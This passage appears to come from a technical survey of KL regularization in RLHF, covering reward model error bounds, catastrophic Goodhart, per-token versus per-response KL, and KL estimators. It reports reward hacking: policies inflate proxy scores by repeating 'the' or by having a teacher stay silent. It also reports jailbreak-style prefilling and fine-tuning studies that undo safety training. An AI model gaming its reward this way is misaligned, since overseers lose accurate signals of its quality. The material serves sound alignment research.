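The mean squared error in these bounds is also an imperfect measure of a reward model's quality. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that multiplying all scores by a positive constant changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n selects. Tang and colleagues note that developers usually can't observe the squared error directly, because preference labels record only which response won each comparison.

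### Unlimited error at almost no KL

The class that policy A exploits is a single flaw of fixed size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider errors with no upper limit, where ever rarer responses have ever larger errors. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(tx)·P(error > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

The reward model's error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the error is heavy-tailed under π_ref and has a finite average, then for any M and any ε > 0, there is provably a policy with an average error above M and a KL from π_ref below ε.

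Suppose, for example, that errors under π_ref follow a Pareto distribution, where the probability of an error above x is x⁻³ for every x of at least 1. The average error is then 1.5. Suppose another policy raises the probability of errors above a threshold t to 10/t, but keeps the relative probabilities within each side of the threshold the same. Errors above t average 1.5t, so they contribute 15 to the new average whatever t is. The KL is roughly (10/t)·log(10t²), which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

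| Threshold t | Probability of a larger error, π_ref | Probability of a larger error, π | KL (nats) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 16.3 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.020 | 16.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 16.5 |

The first row has the same probabilities as policy A. In the last row, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy in all but one response in 100,000, but its average error is 11 times as high. If the policy raises the probability to t^(−0.8) instead of 10/t, the average error grows without limit as the KL falls to zero.

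An exponential tail would prevent this. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t), raising that probability to 10/t would require a KL that approaches 10 nats as t grows. A tenfold increase in t makes errors above t 1,000 times rarer in the Pareto case, but far rarer than that in the exponential case.

The chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 in the first row to about 100 million in the last, so the chi-squared bound still holds. But if the probability of an error above x fell only as x⁻², the mean squared error would be infinite, and this bound would not limit the average error either.

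Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward is light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), its average under the policy must approach its average under the reference policy as KL goes to zero. Together, the two results mean that a policy can have an extremely high score while being no better than the reference policy. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The result applies to language models because next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over complete responses.

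These theorems show that such policies exist, but training may not reach them. If a response has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference policy, a run that samples a few million responses will almost certainly never produce it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

Training can still reach extreme errors if they grow gradually. Kwa and colleagues trained a billion-parameter language model with PPO and adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. They treated an ordinary reward model's score as the true reward and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often a response contained the word "the". Midway through training, the responses were still reasonable but used the word unusually often. Later they consisted largely of "the", and the proxy score exceeded a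 billion. Capping the rewards would have prevented this.

### When light-tailed errors are harmless

Kwa and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for light-tailed errors. Suppose the score is the true reward plus an error, the two are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Then the average true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the weight β of the KL penalty goes to zero.

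Independence is what makes this work. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(score/β), which equals

exp(true reward/β) · exp(error/β).

If the true reward and the error are independent under π_ref, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true reward, so the policy achieves the same true reward as it would with a perfect reward model and the same β. The error only adds to its KL and inflates its score.

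The result can fail if the errors are light-tailed but not independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exactly right unless the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error then averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet a score above 10 almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, because an error of that size is far more common than a true reward of 10. However strictly a developer selects for high scores, the average true reward stays below 1. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is actually 1, because the better of the mediocre responses need a smaller error to reach the same score.)

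Heavy-tailed errors also cause problems when a developer keeps only the responses that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward of the kept responses back to the reference policy's average, because extreme scores nearly always come from extreme errors.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n under these conditions with n up to 65,536. With normally distributed errors, the true reward rose throughout. In five of six cases with moderately heavy tails, it began to fall at an n of about 100 or 1,000, a KL of only 3.6 or 5.9 nats. With the heaviest tail they tried, the true reward never rose clearly above its starting point. The limit on best-of-n's density ratio therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization when errors are heavy-tailed.

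### Do reward models have heavy-tailed errors?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. They had no true rewards from which to calculate errors, so they looked at the models' scores instead. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, although a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward could in principle cancel each other out.

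They first scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each reward model. The OpenAssistant model's scores were roughly normal, and Starling's results were ambiguous. They then used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 2 7B-chat, which resembles a real reference policy much more than random tokens do. These scores were also roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy upper tail. But 16,000 texts probably wouldn't include any response from a one-in-a-million class like the one in policy A.

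To look further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences with the highest possible Starling score. Their search method, originally developed to find text that defeats a language model's safety training, uses gradients to change tokens step by step. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7, or about −10 per token, so it was close to random text.

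Suppose a policy gives this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matches Llama. Its KL is approximately

0.01·(log 0.01 + 1,339.7) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and its average score rises by only 0.01·(2.24 + 0.33), or 0.026. The same KL would allow a policy to give only the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses, which would raise the score far more. Policy A gains about 0.95 points of error per nat, but this sequence adds only 0.002 points of score per nat. An error is cheap to exploit only if it is large relative to the logarithm of the response's rarity.

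The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so Kwa and colleagues can't rule out sequences with much higher scores. They also expect that future rewards may be heavy-tailed, especially those based on real-world outcomes. Limiting rewards to a fixed range would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it can introduce a different error. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and capped rewards would not train a trading system to account for the size of the largest gains and losses.

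If reward models have light-tailed errors, the heavy-tail theorem can't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors depend on the true reward, so the features that raise the score most also make responses worse. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the two reward models they tested had lighter tails than those Gao and colleagues used. Either way, they conclude that KL regularization alone can't explain why training with flawed reward models has worked so far.

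### When the reference policy makes unusual behaviour cheap

The KL of an exploit also depends on its probability under the reference policy. Policy A's KL is 1.06 nats because the overrated class has a probability of one in a million under π_ref. If that probability were one in a thousand, the same 10% share would produce a KL of 0.37 nats. If it were one in a trillion, the KL would be 2.44 nats. The average error would be 1.0 in all three cases.

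*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reference policy can give too much probability to behaviour that people would never show. A language model learns to imitate people from a finite amount of text. That text doesn't determine what people would do in an unfamiliar situation, so the model has to give some probability to many behaviours. An optimized policy can then make one of these behaviours more likely at a small KL.

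A policy can have a small KL from the reference policy but a large KL from the people the reference policy imitates. Suppose the reference policy matches people except that 0.5% of the time it takes an action they never take. The KL from people to the reference policy, which imitation training reduces, is then only 0.005 nats. An optimized policy identical to the reference policy has zero KL from it but infinite KL from people, because it sometimes takes that action.

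Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until something happens that has never happened before, and from then on predicts reward-seeking behaviour. Because both fit the imitator's past data equally well, a variant whose program is Δ bits longer keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.

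The imitator is a mixture of all these hypotheses. By the same reasoning as for pooled data, a policy that follows the reward-seeking variants after the event has a KL of at most about Δ·log 2 nats, or 14 nats for 20 extra bits. This bound covers all the policy's later actions, however many there are. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before remain possible, and the complexity of the simplest one grows extremely slowly.

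Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in a real language model, using Mixtral 8x7B, which was trained only to predict text. One copy played a student, and they trained a policy to play the teacher, with another copy as the reference. The reward was how positive a small sentiment model rated the student's replies. They set a strict KL limit of 10 or 20 nats on the whole conversation instead of using a penalty.

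With 20 nats of KL, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also tended to stay silent, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few empty turns, because once the transcript contained several of them, further empty turns were likely under the reference policy. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the unoptimized teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 89% with the 20-nat teacher.

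A KL of 10 nats is enough for a policy to produce only conversations from a set that makes up one in 22,000 of the reference policy's output. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the 10-nat policy was further from human behaviour than from the reference policy.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that optimization can amplify a simple, unusual behaviour within a modest KL limit. But the theory assumes that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple because a short program can describe the search for reward. The experiment doesn't test that assumption, because silence is simple for a different reason. The theory is also about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which no actual language model is.

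Replacing KL with total variation distance would make the problem worse. The total variation distance from the reference policy is 0.1 for policy A and 0.65 for policy B, so A, the harmful policy, would look much closer. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the reference policy imitates people perfectly.

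Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy instead. Their policy gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any of a set of plausible hypotheses about human behaviour. If the set contains the correct hypothesis, this probability is never higher than the true probability that a person would take the action, so a limit on KL from this policy also limits KL from human behaviour. The probabilities can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues have no practical way to compute such a policy for a language model, and they warn that an ensemble of models could miss the hypothesis that matters.

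## Should KL be counted per token or per response?

KL per response is usually the right measure for questions about reward model error, because reward models score whole responses and the bounds on their error apply at that level too. KL per token is useful for comparing texts of different lengths and for finding where in a response two policies differ. Neither measures whether the reward model is wrong about the changes in the policy's responses.

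### The chain rule

Because token probabilities multiply, the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens:

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t log[π(y_t|x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)].

Here y_t is the t-th token and y_<t is the prefix, meaning all the tokens before it. Now average over responses from π. After a given prefix, π chooses the next token, so the average of the t-th term over that choice is the token-level KL at that prefix. Averaging over prefixes too gives the chain rule, as stated by Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*:

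KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[Σ_t KL(π(·|x, y_<t)‖π_ref(·|x, y_<t))].

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) counts the end-of-response marker as a token, so a policy that differs from the reference only in when it stops still has a positive KL.

The prefixes have to come from the optimized policy. Suppose responses have two tokens. The reference policy opens with "Yes" 90% of the time and "Well" 10% of the time, while the optimized policy uses each half the time. After "Yes" the two policies continue identically, but after "Well" the token-level KL is 2 nats. The first token always contributes 0.51 nats, and the second token's contribution depends on the source of the prefixes:

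| Source of the prefixes | Sum of token-level KLs |
|---|---|
| Optimized policy | 0.51 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.51 |
| Reference policy | 0.51 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.71 |
| Fixed text that opens with "Yes" | 0.51 |
| Fixed text that opens with "Well" | 2.51 |

Only the first row is the sequence-level KL. Sampling prefixes from the reference policy underweights text that optimization has made common.

Averaging the log-ratios of whole responses sampled from π_ref gives −KL(π_ref‖π), the negative of the forward KL. Rafailov and colleagues estimated the forward KL from the preferred responses in their dataset, which resemble the reference policy's output because developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on them. Win rates rose and then fell as the square root of the forward KL increased, much as they did with reverse KL. Tang and Munos point out that the forward KL needs prefixes from π_ref, so reversing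 only the token-level KLs while still taking prefixes from π does not give the forward KL.

### Three ways to average

Let D_i be the sum of the token-level KLs along response i, L_i its length in tokens, and n the number of responses in a batch. Three averages are in use:

- sum per response: (1/n)·Σ D_i
- mean within each response: (1/n)·Σ (D_i/L_i)
- mean over all tokens: Σ D_i / Σ L_i

The sum over each response's tokens estimates the sequence-level KL. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, uses the mean instead, dividing each response's penalty by that response's length. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the full objective. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, divide by the total number of tokens in the batch. A single training script can mix conventions. Lambert's sample code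 for GRPO averages the loss within each response but averages one of its monitoring statistics over all tokens.

Counting KL per token rather than per response can change which policy appears to have moved furthest from the reference. In this made-up batch, three policies each answer three short questions and one long one. Policy R gives long answers to all four.

| Policy | Each short question | Long question | Sum per response | Mean within each response | Mean over all tokens |
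|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 tokens, 10 nats | 1,700 tokens, 17 nats | 11.75 | **0.078** | 0.024 |
| Q | 100 tokens, 1 nat | 1,700 tokens, 85 nats | 22 | 0.020 | **0.044** |
| R | 2,000 tokens, 30 nats | 2,000 tokens, 30 nats | **30** | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Each average puts a different policy furthest from the reference. P is highest when per-token KL is averaged within each response and then across responses, because its three short answers changed a lot per token and each counts as much as the long one. Q is highest when KL is averaged over all tokens, where its long answer counts most because it contains 85% of the tokens. R is lowest on both per-token averages but has the highest KL per response.

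*MiGrATe* (2025) mentions another option, dividing the summed loss by a constant, which comes from a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO. Dividing the summed KL by a constant would rank policies in the same order as the sum per response.

### How length enters

A limit on KL per token becomes looser as responses get longer. At 0.02 nats per token, a 200-token response has a KL of 4 nats and a 2,000-token response has a KL of 40 nats. The typical probability ratio increases from about 55 to about 2 × 10¹⁷, and the sub-Gaussian bound on the rise in average error grows from 2.8σ to 8.9σ.

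Length explains much of the log-ratio for some policies. Rafailov and colleagues modelled each response's log-ratio as a multiple of its length, and the fit was much closer for their smallest model than for the two larger ones.

Length also matters when developers subtract the KL from the reward. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) notes that a summed penalty with weight β acts like a per-token average with weight β times the length, which can favour short outputs. With a β of 0.05 and a KL of 0.02 nats per token, the penalty is 0.2 points for 200 tokens and 2 points for 2,000. A per-token average removes this pressure, but extra text can dilute a large divergence. If a 100-token response has a KL of 10 nats, adding 900 tokens that the reference policy would have written anyway lowers the average from 0.1 to 0.01 nats per token, even though the original 100 tokens are as unusual as before.

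Cohen and colleagues observed something similar in the experiment where a teacher learned to say nothing. They lengthened the conversations while keeping the total KL limit the same, which lowered the KL per token but did not make the teacher behave more normally. Empty replies were about as frequent as before under the 10-nat limit and more frequent under the 20-nat limit. Most of the KL comes from the switch to silence, so a longer conversation mainly adds turns after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

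### Penalties on each token

The choice between a sequence-level and a token-level penalty also affects what the policy learns. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) compares their gradients. With a token-level penalty, the update to a token's probability depends only on that token's log-ratio, whereas with a sequence-level penalty it depends on the sum of that log-ratio and those of all later tokens.

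In the two-token example, a sequence-level penalty discourages "Well" partly because of the 2 nats that follow it. A token-level penalty leaves out those 2 nats when adjusting the first token's probability. Tang and Munos therefore say that token-level losses give at best a partial gradient of the sequence-level KL.

Zhang and Ba nevertheless recommend the token-level form for reasoning models and search agents. They found that the sequence-level form did not help in these settings, where responses are long and rewards are reliable. This may not hold for learned reward models, whose scores are less reliable. Their main results also combine the token-level penalty with a new estimator and a reference policy that follows the current one, so they don't isolate the penalty's effect.

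The same β can have different effects in different algorithms. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) explains that PPO typically subtracts the log-ratio from the reward, whereas GRPO adds a separate KL term to the loss. A developer who moves a β from one to the other should remeasure the KL.

### Why neither count follows reward model error

Consider two changes to a policy that writes 500-token responses. The first is a mild change of style that adds 0.02 nats per token and doesn't affect the reward model's accuracy. The second is policy A's exploit, a one-in-a-million class of responses that the reward model overrates by 10 points. This time, the class consists of responses that open with a certain three-token phrase, each token of which has a 1% probability under the reference policy given the tokens before it.

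| Change | KL per response | KL per token | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild change of style | 10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Phrase in every response | 13.8 | 0.028 | 10 |
| Phrase in a tenth of responses | 1.06 | 0.002 | 1.0 |

Policy A uses the phrase a tenth of the time, and its KL per token and per response are both about a tenth of those for the harmless change of style, yet the phrase causes all the error. Dividing by length can't fix this, because it divides the KL for each change by the same 500 tokens.

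Measuring KL at each position helps only partly. Of the phrase's 1.06 nats, 0.17 come from the first token, 0.43 from the second and 0.46 from the third. The first token mostly determines whether the policy uses the phrase, but the other two contribute most of the KL. A plot of KL by position would show a change in the opening, but not that the reward model overrates the phrase.

Measurements on real models confirm that style can account for much of the divergence. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared a model with a copy of itself that had also seen the solution to a maths problem. They sorted tokens into style words such as "wait" and "maybe", mathematical terms, and everything else. Across three model sizes and four prompt settings, the average KL ranged from 0.33 to 0.92 nats on style words and from 0.04 to 0.14 nats on mathematical terms. Style words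 dominated training until the researchers capped the contribution of those words.

*EOPSA* (2026) examines the tokens on which a teacher and student diverged during safety training. The classes it considers critical for safety made up 29.0% of these tokens and 48.3% of the KL, so more than half of the KL came from function words and other tokens that it treats as noise. Both papers show that a large share of KL can come from wording that has little to do with the task, but they compare a teacher with a student rather than an optimized policy with its reference, and their word categories don't identify reward model error.

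### Where KL concentrates in a response

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) measured the token-level KL between the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and their base models. The KL was computed at each position of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, which a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo had written. It was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

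Those few tokens had a large effect on behaviour. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained models gave harmful answers more than half the time when the researchers supplied enough of a harmful opening.

This measurement uses fixed text that a safety-trained model would rarely write, so the values don't add up to the model's sequence-level KL. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of fixed unsafe responses. Changing the order of the training examples raised the average suppression at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 nats per token, and the higher figure adds up to more than 700 nats over those positions. Yet a policy that never writes such text can have a small KL. Suppose a base model answers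 harmlessly 31% of the time on every prompt, close to the Llama model's average. A policy that gives only these harmless answers, in their original proportions, has a KL of 1.2 nats.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples and measured its KL from the original on the fine-tuned model's own responses. This measurement does fit the chain rule. The first few tokens again changed most. Six gradient steps raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

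Changes from training can also extend further into a response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's KL from its base stayed high throughout its responses on safety data, including the final answer, but remained very low on general data.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers seems to change relatively few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way. It measures Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed 0.69 nats, at each position in the trained models' answers to competition maths problems. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for the more tightly constrained SimpleRL model. On average, it was highest at the start of a response and rose slightly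 again at the end, but individual responses had isolated peaks throughout.

To test whether the few changed tokens mattered, the researchers let one model write the response and took tokens from the other only where the two diverged strongly:

| Model that wrote the response | Source of replacement tokens | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
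| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

The replacements made up 4% to 10% of the tokens, and most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable in context. A per-token mean spreads the effect of these few choices over hundreds or thousands of nearly unchanged tokens. The experiment measured accuracy, not reward model error, but an exploit of the reward model could plausibly depend on equally few tokens.

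In the same study, supervised fine-tuning produced broader changes. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) similarly found much lower KL from the starting model after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning mainly shifted logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning also shifted many words irrelevant to the task.

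### Agents that use tools

An agent alternates between actions, such as messages or commands, and observations, such as search results or error messages. Let h_t be everything the agent has seen before action a_t, and let o_t be the observation that follows. The probability of a whole trajectory is

Π_t π(a_t|h_t)·P(o_t|h_t, a_t),

where P describes the environment. The reference policy has the same P, so the environment's probabilities cancel in the density ratio. What remains is

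KL = E[Σ_t KL(π(·|h_t)‖π_ref(·|h_t))],

with histories that come from running the optimized policy in the environment. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) uses the same kind of sum over steps in its theory of KL-regularized decisions.

This KL measures how unusual the agent's choices are, not how much they change the environment. Suppose that at some step the reference policy lists the files in a folder 1% of the time and deletes them 1% of the time. Always listing them adds 4.6 nats at that step, and so does always deleting them. A KL limit doesn't restrict how harmful an outcome is, but it does restrict how much more likely the outcome can become than under the reference policy, because merging trajectories with the same outcome never raises the KL.

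The environment's probabilities cancel only if both policies face the same environment. If a search engine has changed since people labelled the reward model's training trajectories, the reward model may receive unfamiliar inputs even when the KL is zero, just as it may when the prompts shift.

Cohen and colleagues define KL more strictly, taking the maximum over possible observations instead of the average. A limit on this KL holds whatever the environment returns, so a large change in the agent's behaviour isn't averaged away when the observations that lead to it are rare.

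Developers have to exclude tool outputs from the calculation. The policy and the reference usually assign different probabilities to a tool's error message, although neither wrote it, so including that text adds spurious log-ratios. Counting tool tokens when dividing by length can also distort the average. If an agent writes 500 tokens with a total KL of 10 nats and receives 9,500 tokens from its tools, its KL is 0.02 nats per token it wrote but only 0.001 per token of the transcript.

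### Choosing and reporting a count

| Question | Suitable count |
|---|---|
| How far could the average error rise, or how rare are the policy's responses under the reference? | Sum per response, or per trajectory for an agent |
| How fast do policies with different response lengths drift? | Mean over all tokens, reported with the lengths |
| How much has the typical response changed per token, whatever its length? | Mean within each response |
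| Where in its own responses has the policy changed? | Token-level KL by position, with prefixes from the policy |
| How would the policy continue an opening it would not choose? | Token-level KL along that fixed text |

Multiplying the mean over all tokens by the average response length gives the sum per response. For policy P in the batch above, this is 0.0235 × 500, or 11.75 nats. The same conversion doesn't work for the mean within each response. For P, it gives 0.0775 × 500, or 38.75 nats, which is more than three times the correct figure.

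For a KL value to be comparable with others, a developer should therefore state the average used and the distribution of response lengths, including any length cap. Readers also need to know the order of the two policies, the source of the prefixes, the prompts and the sampling settings. For agents, the developer should state which tokens count as the agent's own. If the reference policy changed during training, the developer should also give the KL from the original reference.

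## How accurate is a KL value estimated from samples?

A few hundred responses are usually enough to estimate a KL of several nats to within a few percent. But a sample of that size can easily miss a rare behaviour that the reward model badly overrates, so a precise KL estimate is not evidence that the policy lacks such behaviours.

### Why developers have to estimate KL

The sequence-level KL is a sum over all possible responses. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10²³⁵ possible responses of 50 tokens. As Amini and colleagues note, efficient exact methods exist for some very simple language models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, but we should not expect one for neural networks.

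Developers estimate the KL by sampling responses from the policy, calculating a value for each one from the two models' probabilities, which are easy to compute for a single response, and averaging the values. The method is *unbiased* if its estimates equal the true KL on average over many repetitions. How far off a single estimate can be depends on its standard deviation, which for N independent responses is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by √N.

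### Three estimators on one example

The simplest estimator is the log-ratio of each sampled response. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a widely used blog post, calls it k1 and proposes an alternative, k3. With r = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), the inverse of the density ratio, the two are

k1 = −log r

k3 = (r − 1) − log r.

The added term, r − 1, doesn't change the average, because r averages 1 over responses from π. Weighting each response's ratio π_ref/π by its probability under π and summing gives the sum of π_ref, which is 1. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, because log r is never larger than r − 1.

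Amini and colleagues propose a third, Rao-Blackwellized estimator. It replaces each sampled token's log-ratio with the exact token-level KL at that position, computed over the whole vocabulary, and sums these values over the response. By the chain rule, the average of this sum over sampled responses is again the sequence-level KL. The estimator is named after a statistical theorem about replacing a random quantity with its conditional average.

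In the earlier toy case, π_ref gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and π gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If A and B start with the same token and C starts with a different one, the token-level KL at the first token is 0.511 nats. At the next step, it is 0.148 nats after the token that A and B share, and zero after C's first token because only one continuation is possible.

| Response | Probability under π | k1 | k3 | Rao-Blackwellized |
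|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.10 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

All three are unbiased, but a k1 estimate from a single response would be negative 20% of the time. Schulman also describes k2, half the squared log-ratio, which is never negative either but is biased. In this example, its average is 0.77, which is 31% too high.

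### The responses must come from the policy itself

These averages are correct only for responses sampled from π. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 applied to tokens from any other source is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

Sampling settings can cause this problem. Sampling from the toy policy with a top-p of 0.8 produces only B and C, with probabilities of 0.375 and 0.625. If the estimators still use the original probabilities from the table, k1 averages 1.01 and k3 averages 0.51. The KL is 0.585 for the original policy and 1.23 for the restricted policy that produced the responses. Both estimates differ from both of these values, but neither looks wrong.

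Responses from a slightly older version of the policy need a correction too, for which Amini and colleagues use importance weighting.

### Why k3 can fail at larger KLs

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005 nats, k1's standard deviation was 20 times the true KL, while k3's was 1.42 times. At 0.5 nats, the ratios were 2 and 1.7, so k3 had lost most of its advantage. Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator." In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold in general, because k3 can have severe bias or infinite variance when the two distributions have different tails.

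Schulman's example shows the problem when the distributions are further apart. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a KL of K nats, k1 has a standard deviation of √(2K) and k3 has a standard deviation of √(e^(2K) − 1 − 2K).

| True KL (nats) | Standard deviation of k1 | Standard deviation of k3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
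| 10 | 4.5 | 22,000 |

Above about 0.63 nats, k3 is worse than k1 because its r term is enormous for outcomes that the reference produces far more often than the policy does. At 10 nats, r is close to zero for nearly every sample, so k3 is about one nat lower than k1 on those samples. Extremely rare samples with a huge r make up the difference on average, so k3 is unbiased, but a typical batch contains none of them and gives an estimate almost one nat too low.

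Training code usually applies k3 to each token and adds up the results. This is much more stable than applying k3 to the whole response, because the ratio for a single token is rarely as extreme as the ratio for a whole response.

The relative error of k1 shrinks as KL grows. With 100 samples, the standard error is twice the true KL when the true KL is 0.005 nats, but 4.5% of it when the true KL is 10 nats. The choice of estimator therefore matters most when the policy has hardly moved from the reference, which is also when distribution shift is the smallest concern.

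### The film-review experiment

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a real language model. Their reference was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews, and their policy was the same model after further training to write positive ones. They took the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 responses to each. They then calculated the KL estimates a developer would have obtained with only one response per prompt, and repeated this 4,000 times.

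Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with their own policy and reported the spread for single responses in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*.

| Estimator | Amini and colleagues, average over 512 prompts | Re and colleagues, single response |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.69 ± 3.32 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.69 ± 2.05 |
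| k3 on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.47 ± 35.67 |

The first column looks far more precise because each estimate in it averages 512 responses, one per prompt. Dividing 3.32 by √512 gives 0.15, which is close to Amini and colleagues' 0.16. An estimate for a single prompt from a single response would typically be off by about 3 nats, half the KL.

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator reduced the spread of the estimates by about a third. In the replication, k1 needed 2.6 times as many responses to reach the same precision. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator requires both models' full next-token distributions instead of just the probabilities of the sampled tokens, but the policy already computes its own distribution during sampling.

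k3 on whole responses failed for the reason that the normal distributions illustrate. The policy had learned to avoid negative reviews, which the reference still wrote often. When the policy occasionally produced one, r was extremely large. This happened mostly with neutral prompts and prompts that invited a negative review.

The estimate was also 0.48 nats too low. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in computing r, but a shortage of rare responses would have the same effect. The gap between 6.76 and 6.28 means that r averaged about 0.52 in their samples instead of 1, so responses that should have supplied nearly half the average were missing or miscalculated.

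A different weight on the extra term doesn't help much. In −log r + λ(r − 1), the weight that minimizes the spread is

λ = [KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)] / χ²(π_ref‖π).

The ideal weight for the toy policies is 0.97, so k3's weight of 1 is almost ideal. For the normal distributions at 10 nats, the ideal weight is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which makes the estimator almost identical to k1. When Amini and colleagues fitted the weight to their samples, the spread was 0.16, the same as for k1. In the replication, the fitted weight gave a single-response spread of 11.44, more than three times that of k1.

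### How much exact next-token KLs help

Re and colleagues also compared k1 and the Rao-Blackwellized estimator on larger models. The benefit of Rao-Blackwellization was greatest for policies close to the reference. Between successive versions of Google's Gemma-2 9B from one preference-training run, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator was as accurate with one response as k1 was with 9 to 17. Between the last version and the original model, k1 needed about 3 responses to match it. For Tülu 3, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, the figure was 1.3. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator removes the randomness in the choice of each next token, but the result still depends on which prefixes are sampled from the policy.

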